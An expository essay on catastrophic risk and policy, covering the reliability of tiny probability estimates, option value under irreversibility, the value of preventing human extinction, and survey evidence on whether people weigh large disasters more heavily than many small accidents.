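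Their method is weakest here because the answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which nobody can measure. In the one-in-a-billion example, lowering that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the total probability only two in a billion. A low figure may be reasonable when a disaster requires several unlikely things to be true. To destroy the Earth, the collider would have to create black holes that lose their electric charge, grow quickly and don't evaporate, and a mistake in the proof that this can't happen doesn't make it likely.

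### Can error make the risk smaller?

Critics can reply that a flawed argument might have overestimated the danger rather than underestimated it. Under the formula, the possibility of a flaw raises the estimate if disaster is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and lowers it if disaster is less likely.

Doubt about the argument can raise or lower a moderate estimate, but the change is small. If a report puts a risk at 10% and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the corrected risk must lie between 9.99% and 10.09%. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, since a probability can't be less than zero, but it has a great deal of room to rise. Doubt normally lowers an estimate very close to 100%, because there is almost no room above it.

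The reply also succeeds when the same doubt applies equally to every option. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world by some unknown mechanism, but the same is true of holding on to it. Ord and colleagues explain that the two doubts cancel out when there is no reason to think either action is more dangerous. An official deciding whether to ban a technology should therefore ask whether the ban could also cause a disaster, for instance by leaving people without a defence against some other hazard.

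Some small probabilities can be trusted. Lottery organisers can rely on a figure of one in ten million because they know how the draw works and have sold many millions of tickets. For a disaster without such a record, independent safety arguments can help. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when the arguments fail, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The improvement is smaller if both arguments rely on the same theory, because one mistake could invalidate both. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing whether a model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. Engineers estimating the risk of a reactor meltdown, for example, can compare their predicted rate of pump failures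 with the actual rate.

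## What does it add that a loss cannot be undone?

An official who distrusts an estimate can sometimes wait for a better one. Waiting is sensible if people can repair any harm that happens in the meantime, but dangerous if they can't.

### What "irreversible" means

Taken literally, every loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working can never get the afternoon back. Permanence alone does not justify a policy, because a permanent loss can be trivial, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. People who object that a loss is irreversible usually mean something narrower, and different arguments depend on different meanings.

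| Meaning | Example | Argument that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically permanent | A species dies out | Some things are unique, so nothing can replace them |
| Too costly to reverse | A motorway crosses a forest that people could replant only at great expense | It pays to keep options open while learning more |
| Ends all later choices | Humanity dies out | The loss includes everything that would have come afterwards |

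Sunstein connects the permanence of a loss with the idea that people don't value a species the way they value money, so no payment makes up for losing it. This describes the kind of loss, and he accepts that it doesn't settle how much to spend on prevention. The argument for keeping options open is more precise.

### Why waiting can beat the best average

The classic case is a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that if logging is irreversible and the authorities will learn more about its costs and benefits, they should count the loss of options against logging. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

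Suppose a town can build a harbour on a marsh now, later or never. All amounts are in millions of dollars at today's value. The harbour would earn 6 in the first period and 60 in the second. The marsh earns nothing in the first period and is worth either 20 or 80 in the second, with equal probability, depending on how well it protects the town from floods. A survey will reveal which value is correct before the second period begins.

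| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| Keep the marsh for good | 0 | 50 on average | 50 |
| Wait, then build whatever the survey finds | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then follow the survey | 0 | ½ × 60 + ½ × 80 = 70 | 70 |

The town does better by waiting, even though building now looks best on today's averages. If the town waits, it can learn what the marsh is worth, then build if the value is 20 or keep the marsh if the value is 80. That plan is worth 70, which is 4 more than building now.

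The quasi-option value is 10, the difference between waiting with the survey and waiting without it. If D and P are the second-period values of developing and preserving, it equals

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

This can't be negative, because anyone who receives information can ignore it.

The 70 in this example is itself an expected value, so the example doesn't count against expected value. It is the correct one because it covers the whole decision tree, including what the town will do after each result. The comparison of averages treats the marsh as worth 50, as if the town would have to keep it even after finding that it was worth only 20. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, substituted averages in this way. Sunstein recommends an "irreversibility premium"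 for such cases. Adding one can correct a comparison of averages, but an analyst who has already worked through the whole tree would then be counting the same benefit twice.

Waiting can be better even if the harbour can be removed, as long as removing it is expensive enough. If the town could restore the marsh at a cost of c, up to 20, building now would be worth 76 − c/2. Waiting would then be better if restoration cost more than 12, and building now would be better if it cost less.

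The survey also has to be right about 87% of the time for waiting to be better than building at once. If it were right only 75% of the time, waiting would be worth 62.5, and the town should build at once.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar concept for firms deciding when to build a factory. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that the two concepts measure different things, although Fisher presents them as equivalent. Quasi-option value, which is 10 here, is what learning is worth to someone who has preserved the site. The Dixit–Pindyck value, which is 4, is the net gain from preserving it when learning is possible. An analyst who subtracted 10 from the net benefit of waiting would wrongly conclude that the town should build.

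### Does more learning always call for more caution?

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) showed that people who expect more information keep more options open when they face an all-or-nothing, irreversible choice like the harbour. The same is true in his model of a planner who decides how much farmland to turn into highways.

A household can't get back money it has spent, but that doesn't necessarily mean it should spend less now if it is about to learn its investment returns. Epstein found that the answer depends on the household's coefficient of relative risk aversion. Better information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the household better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. The household saves more if its coefficient is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the prospect of information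 makes no difference.

The effect can be small. For example, a household with a coefficient of 2 might divide its wealth between three periods, knowing that whatever it sets aside for the last period will either double or halve. It should save 67.9% of its wealth in the first period if it will learn which only at the end, and 67.6% if it will learn before its second decision.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the preference for flexibility holds much more widely than Epstein's results suggest. They define this preference as a move towards the choice that leaves the most room for later decisions, which need not be the smallest investment. They consider the remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. The dispute matters most when a government is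 choosing how much to emit or invest, and much less when it is deciding whether to destroy something outright.

### When prevention is irreversible too

A bigger complication is that money spent on prevention, such as fitting filters to a power station, often cannot be recovered. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting tension for a society between emitting less now, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste.

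In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears annually. The policy's expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so it passes a standard cost-benefit test.

However, the harm per ton is equally likely to be $10 or $30 a year, and the government will learn which in ten years. If it waits, it will adopt the policy only if the harm is $30. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and causes an expected $1.24 billion of additional damage, so it is better by about $90 million.

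If only 1% of the pollution disappeared each year, the expected damage from waiting would be $1.49 billion and the government should act now. This change makes the pollution harder to undo, but it also raises the policy's expected benefit to $3 billion, so the example doesn't isolate the value of keeping options open.

Pindyck then keeps the average harm at $20 but spreads the possibilities further apart, to $0 and $40. With the original 2% decay rate, waiting is now better by about $500 million, even though the worst case is worse. In the bad case the government adopts the policy whether it acts now or waits, but in the good case waiting saves it from spending $2 billion on a policy with no benefit.

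This reasoning depends on the policy still working in ten years. If delay made it useless, waiting would forgo its entire $500 million net benefit. So Pindyck's result doesn't support delay when a disaster would leave no chance to respond.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), the government can act at any time, and the future harm per ton of pollution always remains uncertain. If that harm has no trend but varies randomly by about 20% a year, and the discount rate is 4%, then under Pindyck's formula the government should wait until the policy's expected benefit is twice its cost. In this version damage is proportional to pollution, so there is no threshold beyond which a little more pollution becomes disastrous.

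Pindyck also describes an earlier model by Kolstad in which pollution never disappears. In that model, faster learning means that society should emit less at first if all the costs of prevention can be recovered, but it could mean emitting either more or less if some cannot. One response is to choose measures that are easy to withdraw. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, an economic study of greenhouse gases, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

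In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner applied the options argument to climate change, arguing that modest emission cuts would buy an option to slow warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein objects that Posner leaves out the irreversible costs of the cuts, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could also cause irreversible harm. He still thinks the likely losses from climate change justify greater investment in cutting emissions. That conclusion depends on comparing the losses on both sides, and a rule against irreversible harm doesn't provide that comparison by itself.

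### Counting lost generations

Learning is useful only if somebody is left to act on it. Human extinction would remove the decision-makers, their options and every later generation.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

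If only the deaths of people alive now count, Parfit is wrong that the step from 99% dead to everyone dead is worse than the step from no deaths to 99%. With 8 billion people alive, the first 99% is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1% is 80 million. Rheinberger and Treich's definition of catastrophe also makes the final step the smaller one, because it considers only how many of the existing population die.

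Parfit's reason was that the Earth could remain habitable for at least a billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If humanity lasted only another 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion people born in each, that would be 100 trillion lives. Even if the 80 million survivors had only a 1% chance of rebuilding such a future, killing them would prevent an expected trillion lives, over 100 times the number of people already killed.

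This depends on whether it is bad that people who could have lived never exist. Some philosophers deny that it is. Jan Narveson held that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die and for anyone whose hopes depend on later generations, but the trillions of people who would never be born are not victims. Parfit also thought that people who don't accept utilitarianism could agree with him, because extinction would end the sciences, the arts and moral progress when they may have barely begun. That reason doesn't require counting unborn people as victims, but it is much harder to quantify.

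Posner put a dollar value on extinction. Valuing 12 billion people at $28 million each gives a loss of $336 quadrillion, or roughly 3,000 years of the world's current output. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $336 billion.

Nobody could ever pay such a sum, but this doesn't matter for small risks, because economists derive the value of a life from what people will pay for slightly more safety. A value of $28 million means that a person would pay about $28 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, and twelve billion people paying $28 each would produce the $336 billion. The method fails for large risks. At a 10% chance of extinction, it would justify spending about 300 years of world output, which people don't have.

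The result also depends heavily on the value chosen, and Posner's other figure, $600 trillion, is 560 times lower. It comes to $50,000 for each of 12 billion people. That is a strange number of people to count, since it exceeds the number now alive but leaves out almost all the future people Parfit had in mind. The $336 quadrillion is therefore better seen as an illustration than as a measurement of what extinction would cost. It shows that a small chance of extinction can justify large spending, even without counting distant generations.

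### How much future is there to lose?

Parfit's comparison is persuasive mostly because it assumes a long future, but a society that faces other dangers may not have one. Preventing one catastrophe would then achieve less, just as curing one disease does less for a patient who will probably die of another soon afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023).

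In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v. If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, they would be certain to survive this century and would then face the same prospects as before. The total would rise to 5v, a gain of one century's value. With a risk of 0.1% per century, the total would rise from 999v to 1,000v, which is the same gain.

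The comparison is starker for equal reductions in probability. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a century when the continuing risk is 0.1%, but only half a year when it is 20%. In this model, a high continuing risk makes each percentage point less valuable to remove, which counts against the argument, often made, that reducing the risk of extinction must be enormously valuable because the risk is high.

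One reply is that the danger may be temporary. If humanity gets through an unusually dangerous period, it could have a long and fairly safe future. The table shows the value of removing all of this century's risk if the risk stayed at 20% per century for a time and then fell to 0.1%.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| This century only | 200 centuries |
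| 10 centuries | 28 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 1 century |

The reply therefore works only if the danger falls soon and sharply, and Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect this. Someone who is unsure can still average over the possibilities. A 10% chance that the high risk ends with this century, and a 90% chance that it lasts forever, gives an expected gain of about 21 centuries. This uses expected value correctly, but nearly all of the result comes from a guess about risks in the distant future, for which there is no record.

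Later centuries may also be better or more populous. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing this century's 20% risk adds five times the first century's value. If all centuries are worth the same, it adds only one century's value. Some precautions also reduce risk in later centuries. Halving the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against temporary measures, though even one extra century would mean billions of lives.

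Discounting can reduce the value of the future much more than Thorstad's argument does. At 3% a year, an endless future in which every year is equally good is worth only about 33 times the present year. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century lowers this to about 31 times. In a model by Narain and Fisher, a catastrophe permanently reduces utility to zero, and Pindyck notes that the possibility of such a catastrophe acts like a higher discount rate. An official who already discounts at 3% will hardly care how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

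It makes sense to discount money because people can invest it and later generations may be richer. It is harder to justify discounting lives merely because they come later, and Parfit rejected doing so. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. The chance that humanity will be extinct by then is a better reason to give future lives less weight, but an analyst who has already included extinction risk in the calculation can't use it again to justify the 3%.

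## Do people judge one large disaster to be worse than many small accidents?

Surveys and experiments since the 1980s have mostly found that people do not mind one accident with N deaths more than N accidents with one death each, at least for accidents that kill up to a few hundred people. Many people who write safety rules believe that the public does mind the single large accident more, and Farmer steepened the line on his diagram for this reason.

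### Why accident records don't reveal preferences

The belief first drew support from accident statistics. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr suggested using such statistics to infer which risks a society accepts. As Rheinberger and Treich recount, nuclear engineers then argued that people seem to accept everyday hazards but worry about possible catastrophes. In 1975 the physicist Richard Wilson proposed that N deaths in one accident should count as much as N² separate deaths. A year later Joseph Ferreira and Louis Slesin suggested N³ instead, based on records of how often accidents of different sizes happen. An accident that kills ten people would count as 100 separate deaths under Wilson's rule and as 1,000 under theirs.

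To infer preferences from accident frequencies, one has to assume that society has adjusted its safety measures until accidents of every size do the same total harm. Under that assumption, if accidents ten times as large are 1,000 times rarer, each larger accident must be 1,000 times as bad as a smaller one.

But the same pattern can appear when nobody has any preference about accident size. Suppose an accident can kill ten times as many people only if one more safety barrier fails, and each barrier fails one time in 1,000. Accidents ten times as large will then be 1,000 times rarer. Large earthquakes are also rarer than small ones, for reasons unrelated to public attitudes.

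The cost of prevention also affects which accidents happen. Suppose an authority values every prevented death at $5 million. Each year it faces 100 accidents that would each kill one person and cost $10 million to prevent, and one accident that would kill 100 people and cost $100 million to prevent. The authority will prevent only the large accident. An observer who later sees many small accidents and no large ones could easily conclude that the authority gives extra weight to large accidents, although it counts every death equally.

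### Asking people to choose

Researchers have therefore asked people to imagine that they are in charge of public safety and must choose which accidents to reduce. In *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though, as Rheinberger and Treich report, reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

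This result is evidence against even mild catastrophe aversion. Someone who thought 300 deaths together were even slightly worse than 300 separate deaths should have chosen to reduce the large accidents, since that option also had the lower expected toll. In a 1983 experiment, Fischhoff asked people to choose between a fixed number of deaths for sure and a gamble that might kill more people or nobody. He varied the gamble's possible toll from 100 to 100,000, and at least 70% chose the gamble at every level.

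The London Underground commissioned a more detailed survey after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. In 1994 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people, in 30 focus groups, whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*). People who thought the two equally bad would also have disagreed, so Rheinberger and Treich go too far when they report that the 67% thought separate accidents were worse.

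A second question distinguished between these views. In it, London Underground could spend a fixed sum to prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, either in large accidents or in small ones. Of the respondents, 46% chose to prevent small accidents, 23% chose to prevent large ones, and 31% thought the two schemes equally good.

People with a preference then said how many deaths the other scheme would have to prevent to be just as good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later changed their method of averaging, which lowered the figure to 0.79.

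They changed the method because an ordinary average of ratios can contradict itself. If one person values the large-accident scheme twice as highly as the other scheme and a second person values it half as highly, the average ratio is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Inverting the ratios also gives an average of 1.25, so each scheme seems to be worth more than the other. The new method gives each person's preferred scheme a score of 1 and the other a fraction of 1, then compares the average scores. In this example, both schemes average 0.75.

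*Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* (2014) reports P. J. Thomas's objection that this index is biased towards spending too little on large rail accidents. The index does limit how much a strong opinion can count. A person who thinks large accidents are 100 times as important as small ones contributes scores of 1 and 0.01, hardly different from the 1 and 0.1 of someone who thinks they are ten times as important. This limit would matter if a small minority cared intensely about disasters. But in the Underground survey, neither calculation gave large accidents any extra weight.

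Some of the people surveyed also doubted that money could prevent large Underground accidents, since each has a unique and unpredictable cause. They may have chosen to prevent small accidents because they didn't believe both schemes would save the same number of lives.

Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2013) put a similar choice to 453 members of the Swedish public and 194 administrators in fire and rescue services. The public most often preferred to prevent many small accidents rather than one large one, although many people thought the two equally good. The administrators were almost evenly split, with about 40% on each side. Officials who assume the public shares their views could therefore overestimate how much it wants them to focus on large accidents.

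Rheinberger's *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010) estimated how strong such preferences are by having people choose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. He assumed that an accident with N deaths is N^γ times as bad as an accident with one death. Every death counts equally if γ is 1, and Wilson's rule sets γ to 2. Rheinberger estimated γ at 0.84, which makes ten deaths in one accident about as bad as seven deaths in separate accidents.

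He also used a second method, which Abrahamsson and Johansson had applied in 2006 to accidents with up to 1,000 deaths. A participant adjusts the death toll in one gamble until that gamble seems as bad as another. Each answer becomes the starting point for the next question, producing a list of death tolls separated by equal steps in badness. For example, if someone's list ran 100, 220, 380, each extra death would count for less than the one before. Most participants in both studies had exponents below 1.

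### Studies that found catastrophe aversion

A few studies suggest the opposite. *Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 with an independent 1% risk of death for each member. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but with independent risks there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. Of the 118 people asked, 100 preferred the certain death.

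This counts as catastrophe aversion under the formal definition, although two or three deaths would not usually be called a catastrophe. The result also didn't hold up when Keller and Sarin repeated the question in 1988. In their study, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

Hubert and colleagues (1991) interviewed 22 senior French administrators and asked what chance of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with ten deaths. Someone who counted every death equally would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000, respectively. The administrators' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution because these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about other constraints on their decisions.

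In 2006 Itaoka and colleagues studied how much people would pay to reduce deaths from fossil-fuel and nuclear power, in scenarios with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. Participants considered how many people a nuclear accident would kill but not how likely it was. Their answers may therefore reflect fear of nuclear accidents, or difficulty with small probabilities, rather than a general view that deaths are worse when they happen together.

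### How much the studies can show

Rheinberger and Treich classify 13 of the 19 results in their table as favouring the more catastrophic option, three as catastrophe-averse and three as mixed. They conclude that most participants don't want regulators to adopt catastrophe-averse policies for risks to life.

That conclusion is better supported than the idea that people prefer disasters. The Underground and Swedish surveys both found many people who thought the two options equally good, and an exponent of 0.84 is much closer to 1 than to 2. The results are strong evidence against the claim that the public weighs deaths by N² or N³, but they are consistent with some people counting every death the same.

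All the choices about deaths were hypothetical. Few participants had made decisions for a whole society, and they usually had to ignore the cost of prevention. Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them independently than against one that struck others at the same time. They seemed to mind a loss less when others shared it, which may not be true of deaths.

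Another experiment shows how hard it can be to infer attitudes from behaviour. Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave groups of six players €40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose everything. If everyone contributed €2 a round, each player would keep €20 for certain, whereas if nobody contributed, each would keep an expected €4. Only half of the ten groups reached the target. The players couldn't communicate, and later experiments found that groups did far better when they could. The failures are therefore better evidence about trust than about how players felt about a shared disaster.

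The biggest limitation of these studies is that most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Only one in the table, by Sunstein, went as high as 200 million. People who answer questions about a train crash can assume that hospitals, governments and later generations will still exist. Extending Rheinberger's exponent to the deaths of all 8 billion people would make extinction only as bad as about 210 million separate deaths. A survey about road accidents supports neither that conclusion nor the opposite one.

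### Numbing, framing, fairness and dread

One explanation for exponents below 1 is that people become numb to large numbers, much as they notice a candle in a dark room but hardly notice it in a bright one. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues (1997) found that as the number of people at risk increased, participants became largely insensitive to how many an intervention would save. Later researchers suggested that people can't feel the difference between large death tolls, and that knowing how many victims they can't save makes helping the others less satisfying. If numbing is the cause, people's answers may reflect a limit on what they can imagine rather than a considered judgement that additional deaths matter less.

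The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly result in 400 deaths. The other gave a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. When the description mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it presented the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. In a 2001 study by Druckman, 23% chose the certain option when told about deaths, 68% when told about lives saved, and 43% when told about both.

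Olivola and Sagara (2009) showed participants different patterns of death tolls before asking them about the disease, and the patterns affected their choices. This suggests that people judge a death toll partly by comparing it with others they remember.

Concern about fairness can be mistaken for an attitude to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked people to imagine 100 islanders, each with a 15% risk of dying from a disease, and a limited supply of serum. Sharing it equally would reduce everyone's risk to 10%. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5% and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options have an expected toll of ten deaths, but 52 of the 53 participants chose to share the serum equally.

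Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence that people accept catastrophe, because equal sharing makes the death toll vary slightly more. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with sharing and 2.96 without it, too small a difference to notice. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly. The participants were surely choosing fair treatment rather than a greater chance of many deaths.

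Beliefs about blame may have the same effect. In Rheinberger's study, participants said a planner should be held responsible for a series of small accidents but saw rare large ones as chance events.

Dread seems to be the best reason to expect catastrophe aversion. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues found that two factors explained much of how people saw the risks of different technologies. One was how uncertain or unfamiliar a risk seemed. The other was dread, which was associated with gut-level fear, fatal consequences and the possibility of many deaths at once.

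*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with a small, more varied group of Americans. Participants judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies on a scale where the least risky scored 10. Nuclear power averaged 64, compared with 56 for smoking and 50 for motor vehicles, although cars kill far more people every year. Dread and uncertainty still explained the pattern, and dread had become more important. Dread also depended more than before on whether people took the risk voluntarily and could control it.

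Dread therefore mixes the size of an accident with other features of the risk. A person may fear a nuclear accident because they can't control it, and that fear doesn't show whether they would consider 100 deaths together worse than 100 apart. In the Underground survey, people's average answers at first implied that preventing a death in a small Underground accident was worth 1.51 times as much as preventing one on the road. The later method of averaging put the figure at 1.16. The number of deaths in each accident couldn't explain this difference, because the Underground accidents in question were small.

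In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million when a risk affected many people who had little control over it. This figure was 2.8 times the value used for roads and was based on the judgement of experienced decision-makers. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) studied how people would trade off preventing deaths in different settings, including railways. Feelings about the risks affected people's priorities, but much less than the values used in public policy implied. People can evidently dread a hazard without wanting to give up many lives elsewhere to reduce it.

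### How people treat tiny probabilities

Attitudes to catastrophes also depend on how people understand very small chances. In experiments with money, people usually give too much weight to small stated probabilities. Bruhin and colleagues (2010) analysed almost 18,000 choices by 448 people and found that about 80% of the participants distorted probabilities significantly. If people did the same when lives were at stake, rare disasters would get extra weight, and surveys should find catastrophe aversion. Since most surveys don't, Rheinberger and Treich think that other psychological effects are probably stronger.

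Strong emotions can make people almost completely ignore how likely a bad outcome is. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, call this probability neglect. In an experiment they describe, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of an electric shock that was painful but not dangerous. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

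Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read a plain description of the risk, and others read a gruesome account of the cancer. The table gives their average answers.

| Description | To remove a 1-in-100,000 risk | To remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $241 | $59 |
| Gruesome | $250 | $211 |

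The first risk is ten times the second. Students who read the plain description would pay four times as much to remove the first as the second, but those who read the gruesome one would pay only about 1.2 times as much. Each group had 13 to 20 students, so the exact figures mean little, though an earlier study in Chicago had similar results.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein conclude that people overreact to improbable but frightening risks. Overreaction is a more plausible explanation for similar payments to remove these very different risks than people paying too little to remove the larger one. Paying $250 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk already implies a value of $25 million per prevented cancer, and paying $211 to remove a 1-in-1,000,000 risk implies $211 million.

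Fear of rare attacks also affects behaviour outside the laboratory. Some researchers have claimed that Americans who drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001 caused about 1,500 additional road deaths. Spaniards avoided trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings, but car travel and fatal accidents did not increase. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found that people used the Underground less and cycled more after the London bombings of July 2005. Travellers may have reacted in these ways because they thought another attack had become more likely, so their behaviour doesn't necessarily show that people give extra weight to deaths in a large attack.

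People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a rare disaster. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, explain that people tend to overweight a small probability when they read about it but underweight it when they learn from experience. A short run of experience usually contains no disaster. The difference between description and experience helps to reconcile probability neglect with Sunstein's worry that officials will leave the remote problem until last. People can pay too much attention to a rare disaster after a vivid description, yet forget the risk after years without a disaster.

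Perfors and Van Dam then tested how people treat even smaller chances of losing everything. In their first experiment, 519 people started with between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand. Some chose between a small gain with no risk and a larger gain with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all their points. Others chose between a safer option with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything and a riskier one with a 15-in-10,000 chance.

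A slight majority chose the completely safe option when there was one, but most people chose the riskier option when both carried a risk. The riskier option had the higher expected value for people with fewer than 5,000 points, and the safer one did for people with more, but the number of points made no clear difference to what people chose. Participants seemed to notice whether they could lose everything, but not how likely that was or how much they would lose.

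In a second experiment with 485 people, Perfors and Van Dam raised the probabilities of loss so that the safer option always had a much higher expected value. More people still chose the riskier option when both could lead to total loss. No one could lose more than 70 cents from their starting points, so these results may not apply to someone who could lose their home or life.

Participants also had to choose a plan for 2,000 plays. In the first experiment, a 1-in-10,000 risk per play gives an 18% chance of losing everything at least once over 2,000 plays, while a risk 15 times as large gives a 95% chance. Participants were somewhat more cautious than when they chose for a single play. But when both options carried a risk, slightly more of those who stuck to one option throughout chose the riskier option than the safer one.

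## Should policy count deaths for more when many people die together?

Most people in the surveys didn't want policy to give large accidents extra weight, but nearly all the questions concerned accidents too small to disrupt a whole society, so the answers don't settle what policy should do. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard economic method for judging safety rules, also gives large accidents no extra weight, but for a different reason.

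### How cost-benefit analysis values a death

Cost-benefit analysis compares what people would pay for a policy's effects with what the policy costs. For deaths, the analyst takes what people would pay to reduce their own risk slightly and divides it by the change in risk. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) explains that the result is the value of a statistical life. If someone would pay $800 to lower this year's risk of death by one in 10,000, the value is $800/0.0001 = $8 million. Rheinberger and Treich report roughly this figure for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The benefit of a safety measure is then the expected number of deaths it prevents, multiplied by $8 million.

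The value of a statistical life is not the price of a particular person's life. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) points out that the figure far exceeds most people's wealth, so few could pay it even to escape certain death. In theory it rises with a person's wealth, but government analysts nearly always use one value for everyone.

*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) describes three risks to a group of 1,000 people that show why expected value does not depend on whether people die together.

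- Each person has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying.
- There is a 10% chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk, and otherwise nobody faces any. A medicine that is probably safe but might cause cancer is like this.
- There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die together.

In all three cases, each person has a one in 1,000 chance of dying. If people care only about their own survival, each would pay about $8,000 to remove any one of these risks, or $8 million for the group.

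Linnerooth-Buyer stresses that cost-benefit analysis assumes people don't care whether deaths happen together, and gives such deaths no extra weight for that reason. But people might dislike large death tolls or, separately, dislike having one event decide everybody's fate. Cost-benefit analysis treats people as the best judges of their own welfare, so if they would pay extra to avoid such risks, an economist can't consistently dismiss that preference as irrational.

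### Leaders and families

Cost-benefit analysis gives the US President and Vice President no reason to fly separately. If each flight has a 1% chance of a fatal crash, the expected loss is 0.02 deaths, or $160,000 at $8 million per death, whether or not they share a plane.

Suppose that losing both leaders is k times as bad as losing one. The expected harm is 0.01k if they fly together and 0.0198 + 0.0001k if they take separate planes, because one death becomes more likely and two deaths much less likely. Separate planes are better whenever k is above 2, whatever the chance of a crash. Losing both leaders is surely more than twice as bad as losing one, because the Vice President is there to replace the President, a reason that doesn't apply to two tourists.

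Schelling's family of four, choosing among four planes of which one is defective, has a reason to risk dying together. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but splitting up leaves three people to grieve. If each survivor's grief is a tenth as bad as a death, flying separately is as bad as 1.3 deaths, while flying together is as bad as one in expectation.

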